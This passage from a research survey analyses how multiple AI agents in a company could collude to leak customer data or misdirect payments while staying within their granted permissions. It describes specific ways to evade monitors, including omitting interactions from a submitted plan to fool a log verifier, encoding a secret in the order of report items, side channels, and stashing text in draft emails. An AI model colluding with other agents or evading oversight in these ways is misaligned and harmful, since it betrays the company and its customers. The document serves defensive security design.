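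The intersection rule also restricts legitimate work. Reader and Sender have no permissions in common, so neither can use a joint session to get the other's specialist help. Zou and colleagues present a framework and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers. They also say the protocol's scope excludes cases where an agent misuses its authorised capabilities after a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what it reads).

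In *AGENTCAP* (2026), Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume an adversary that may control documents, tool results and messages between agents. Their threat model doesn't mention colluding agents. They write that "communication does not imply authority", meaning that a message from Reader doesn't give Sender permission to query the database. That is correct, but Sender does gain authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense, because it can now disclose the record's contents.

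AgentCap can forbid certain capabilities from being held together in one session, such as reading sensitive data and contacting outsiders. This would stop Reader and Sender only if the check counts what both agents hold, and the paper doesn't make clear that it does. If the check ignores expired tokens, Reader could also look up a record, let its token expire and pass on the text before Sender asks for permission to send email. The wait could be short, since tokens for sending money in the sample banking policy last 30 seconds.

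The Agent Identity Protocol (Prakash, 2026) builds on Biscuit tokens. Both Patil and Zou et al. compare it with their own systems and report that it narrows permissions across several handovers and records where each token came from. Neither of their comparison tables has a row for collusion. The union bound should apply to this protocol, as to any that narrows permissions, under the same assumptions about forgery and mediation.

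*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) can restrict an agent's permissions when another agent in its chain is compromised. After an outside monitor reports the compromise, a trusted policy determines which operations the agents above and below may still perform, without changing their tokens. If the orchestrator is compromised, for example, Sender might lose the right to send email but keep the right to read its inbox. The system also checks each request against a single delegation chain and never combines permissions from separate chains, as the union bound requires.

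Agent-ZTA avoids punishing agents on unrelated branches. That makes sense when one agent has been compromised, but it can protect an accomplice. Reader and Sender are on different branches below the orchestrator, so a report about Reader doesn't automatically restrict Sender. The company could write a policy that suspends every agent working on the same task, but this would also stop honest agents. In either case, the monitor has to detect something first, and two permitted actions may not trigger a report.

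### A test with a colluding agent

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested a colluding agent in *DelegateGuard*. Each agent's grant lists the labels of the data it may move and the destinations it may send that data to. They designed 26 attacks, most of which tried to leak data using only permissions the agents had. In one group of attacks, an agent wrote a secret to shared memory and a colluding sibling agent tried to send it out.

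DelegateGuard allowed 3 of the 26 attacks to leak the secret, compared with 18 when nothing restricted the agents. A simple list of permitted destinations did equally well on this test. In ten other cases, an agent used a cancelled permission or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them all.

The three leaks occurred in a code-review task, where the approved destination was a comment that outsiders could read. In the other tasks, the colluding sibling gained nothing because no agent on the team could send anything outside. The company's agents differ because Sender's job is to email outsiders.

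Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a monitor ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends, and the agent may use a destination that an attacker can observe, there is a way to send any secret there with the monitor's approval. Like a verifier that can't tell whom Reader is acting for, the monitor can't tell a harmless message from one that carries a secret if both have the same sender, purpose, operation, labels and destination.

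Labels could still stop Sender if every customer record carried a label that Sender's grant didn't include. But the monitor in the test relied on the acting agent to declare the labels, and a colluder can declare none. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend that trusted software attach them instead. That software would also have to carry the label over to any summary of a record that Reader writes in its own words. Their system doesn't cover side channels that bypass the monitor.

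### Whether collusion must leave a trace

ElBendary (2026) claims in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* that agents can't coordinate outside approved paths without leaving detectable anomalies in the logs. This seems to contradict Patil's open problem. In this architecture, every approved interaction is a logged operation with a written contract. After a run, an agent submits the plan it followed, and a separate verifier compares the plan with the log.

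The claim assumes, as ElBendary acknowledges, that the logs come from a tamper-resistant mechanism that no agent, including the orchestrator, controls. ElBendary leaves it to future work to show formally that a system meets this condition, and describes the paper's arguments as "not formal proofs".

Even a tamper-resistant log isn't enough. The verifier finds an anomaly if the interactions in the log differ from those in the agent's submitted plan, but Reader could send Sender a hidden message through a channel the log doesn't cover.

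- If Reader includes m in its plan, then m is in P but not in L, and the verifier notices.
- If Reader leaves m out, then m is in neither set. P and L match, and the verifier notices nothing.

A colluding agent would leave the collusive interaction out of the log. Tamper resistance prevents anyone from removing or changing an entry, but it doesn't ensure that every interaction is logged. The argument also requires a complete log, so the system must monitor every channel the agents could use, including ordinary services like the one that carried the OpenAI agents' message board.

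This also resolves the apparent conflict with Patil. If the log covers every channel, someone can find an unapproved interaction in it, but not if the interaction took place on a side channel, which is a channel the log doesn't cover.

Agents can also hide messages in approved interactions. ElBendary regards coordination through an approved operation as visible and therefore not covert. But if Reader sends the orchestrator a report whose items are ordered to spell out an account number, the log entry still looks ordinary. Detecting the message would require examining the report's content, a task the architecture leaves to a separate layer whose effectiveness it doesn't guarantee.

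When the verifier does find a mismatch, it rejects the plan and keeps it out of the agent's long-term memory, but Sender may already have emailed the record by then.

The architecture also resets each agent's working memory after every run, which is more useful against colluders because Sender couldn't keep the text of a record from Monday's session and send it on Tuesday. The agents could get around this by storing the text somewhere else, such as in a draft email. InterSAGE could supply the tamper resistance that ElBendary assumes, because its kernel signs each log entry and links it to the previous one, but the kernel would still record only the interactions that pass through it.

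### What standards bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and it was still collecting comments when Patil wrote. Patil therefore adapted 20 controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53. Two of the adaptations show how easily a control can lose its coverage of collusion when it is adapted for AI agents.

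For separation of duties, Patil requires at least two agents for high-risk operations, a requirement that two colluding agents meet. For control of information flow, Patil requires that personal data not reach agents with a low level of trust. Patil assigns both controls to authority narrowing, which does not count agents or track data. These requirements are Patil's own interpretations of controls in NIST's catalogue. The catalogue also includes SC-31, a control for analysing covert channels, which is not among Patil's 20 controls.

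The IETF documents openly leave gaps that colluders can exploit. Fett and colleagues' standard treats misuse of a key from inside the key's own client as out of scope, and Niyikiza's draft doesn't limit the number or order of permitted calls. Another draft, HDP, which Zou and colleagues review, signs each handover to record which human was behind it, which helps an investigator after a leak.

In their draft report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and colleagues propose a program that holds credentials. The program would stop Reader from giving away its token, but it would also have to control what Reader writes to other agents to prevent it from sharing a customer's details.

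### Which guarantees survive a coalition

The protocols offer much the same guarantees under different names. Some of these guarantees hold unchanged when agents collude, but others need a mechanism that a chain of tokens doesn't provide.

| Guarantee | For one agent | For a coalition | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No widening | Holds if nobody can forge tokens and every request passes the verifier | Holds, up to the union of what outsiders granted the members | A verifier that judges each request under a single chain |
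| Traceable origin | Holds for every recorded action | Holds for each action, but the link between two members' actions may be missing | A log of messages and data as well as tokens, covering every channel |
| Revocation | Holds for future requests | Covers the revoked token and those derived from it, but not an accomplice's separate token | A way to suspend everyone on a task, and short token lifetimes |
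| Budget | Holds if the verifier keeps count | Fails if each member has its own full budget | One ledger for all members, or separate shares that add up to the total |
| Forbidden combinations | Holds if the verifier remembers the agent's past actions | Fails if members act under separate records | One record for all members and sessions, and a complete list of combinations |
| Secrecy | Holds if an agent that can read the secret has no way to send it out | Fails if one member can read the secret, another can send it out and the two can communicate | Isolation, or trusted software that decides what leaves |

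AgentCap's handover rule caps each child's call budget at the parent's, but it doesn't cap the total for several children. It therefore has the budget problem too, unless the system also charges the children's calls to their parent.

### Choosing grants by their union

Token protocols can keep a whole coalition within the combined authority that outsiders granted its members, without knowing who the members are. So for every coalition that the company can't rule out, it should ask whether it could accept any sequence of requests that those combined grants allow, including repeats. If it couldn't, it should narrow a grant or add one of the mechanisms in the table's last column.

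The company's original grants fail this test for every pair.

| Coalition | What the members may do between them | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and Sender | Look up any customer and email anyone | Every customer record leaves the company |
| Reader and Payer | Look up any customer and pay anyone up to $1,000 | Payer puts customer details in the reference line of a payment |
| Sender and Payer | Email anyone and pay anyone up to $1,000 | Sender asks an outsider for false invoices, and Payer pays them one after another |

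The orchestrator fails the test by itself, because it must hold every permission that it passes on. The company can instead have its authorization server issue the three tokens directly. The orchestrator would then need the other agents' help to misuse their permissions. But the server would have to take part in every appointment, and the orchestrator couldn't create a new kind of helper halfway through a task.

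The company can tie Reader's and Sender's tokens to the same open complaint. Reader may look up only the customer who complained, Sender may write only to the address on file for that customer, and neither may change the address. If the two collude, they can send the customer their own record, which the company can probably tolerate as long as the record contains no confidential notes. The company also needs fresh copies of both agents for each complaint, with no shared memory, or Reader could include details from an earlier case.

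This makes both agents less useful. Sender can't answer a prospective customer, or an existing one who writes from a new address. If 50 of its 400 emails a week go to people who aren't on file, a person has to handle those 50. Reader can't notice that the same billing error affects hundreds of accounts. The company could give the job of spotting such patterns to another agent that reports only to a person and has no contact with Sender.

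Payer should pay only approved suppliers, and a ledger should limit Payer's total spending to $1,000 a day. Ordinary software should copy the amount and the reference from the invoice, so that Payer can't write a message in either. Payer could still signal a little to a supplier through the timing of payments. If Payer and Sender collude, they can direct at most $1,000 a day, and only to suppliers that the company has already checked. But a person has to approve each new supplier, and if $1,800 of bills fall due on one day, $800 has to wait.

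A small exception can undo much of this protection. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the agents' grants for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under the narrow grants, even though the monitor worked correctly in both cases.

Software can help to find such exceptions. Before deployment, AgentCap's analyser looks for pairs of capabilities that would let agents read sensitive data and send it outside. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it checked all 28 pairs and found no such pair. It also found that two of the policy's rules conflicted, so nobody could use the permission to delete a customer. The analyser checks capabilities that the policy allows to be held together, so to cover collusion, the company would have to run it on the combined permissions of agents that can talk to each other.

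Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also found that, without any attack, their rules lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Those figures are for all of AgentCap's checks combined. Tying every token to one complaint could reduce completion by more or less than that, depending on how much of the company's work involves several customers.

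Some jobs can't pass the test. Suppose an outside auditor needs a summary of 200 customer accounts. Someone has to read those records and someone has to send the summary, so any grants that allow the job also allow a leak. One remedy is to filter outgoing text, but the filter Tran-Truong and colleagues tested blocked every message containing the secret, including legitimate ones. It prevented all the leaks, but the agents completed only 20% of their harmless tasks. For a quarterly audit, a person can read the summary before it goes out. If the agents sent hundreds of such summaries a day, checking them all would take much of the time the agents were supposed to save.
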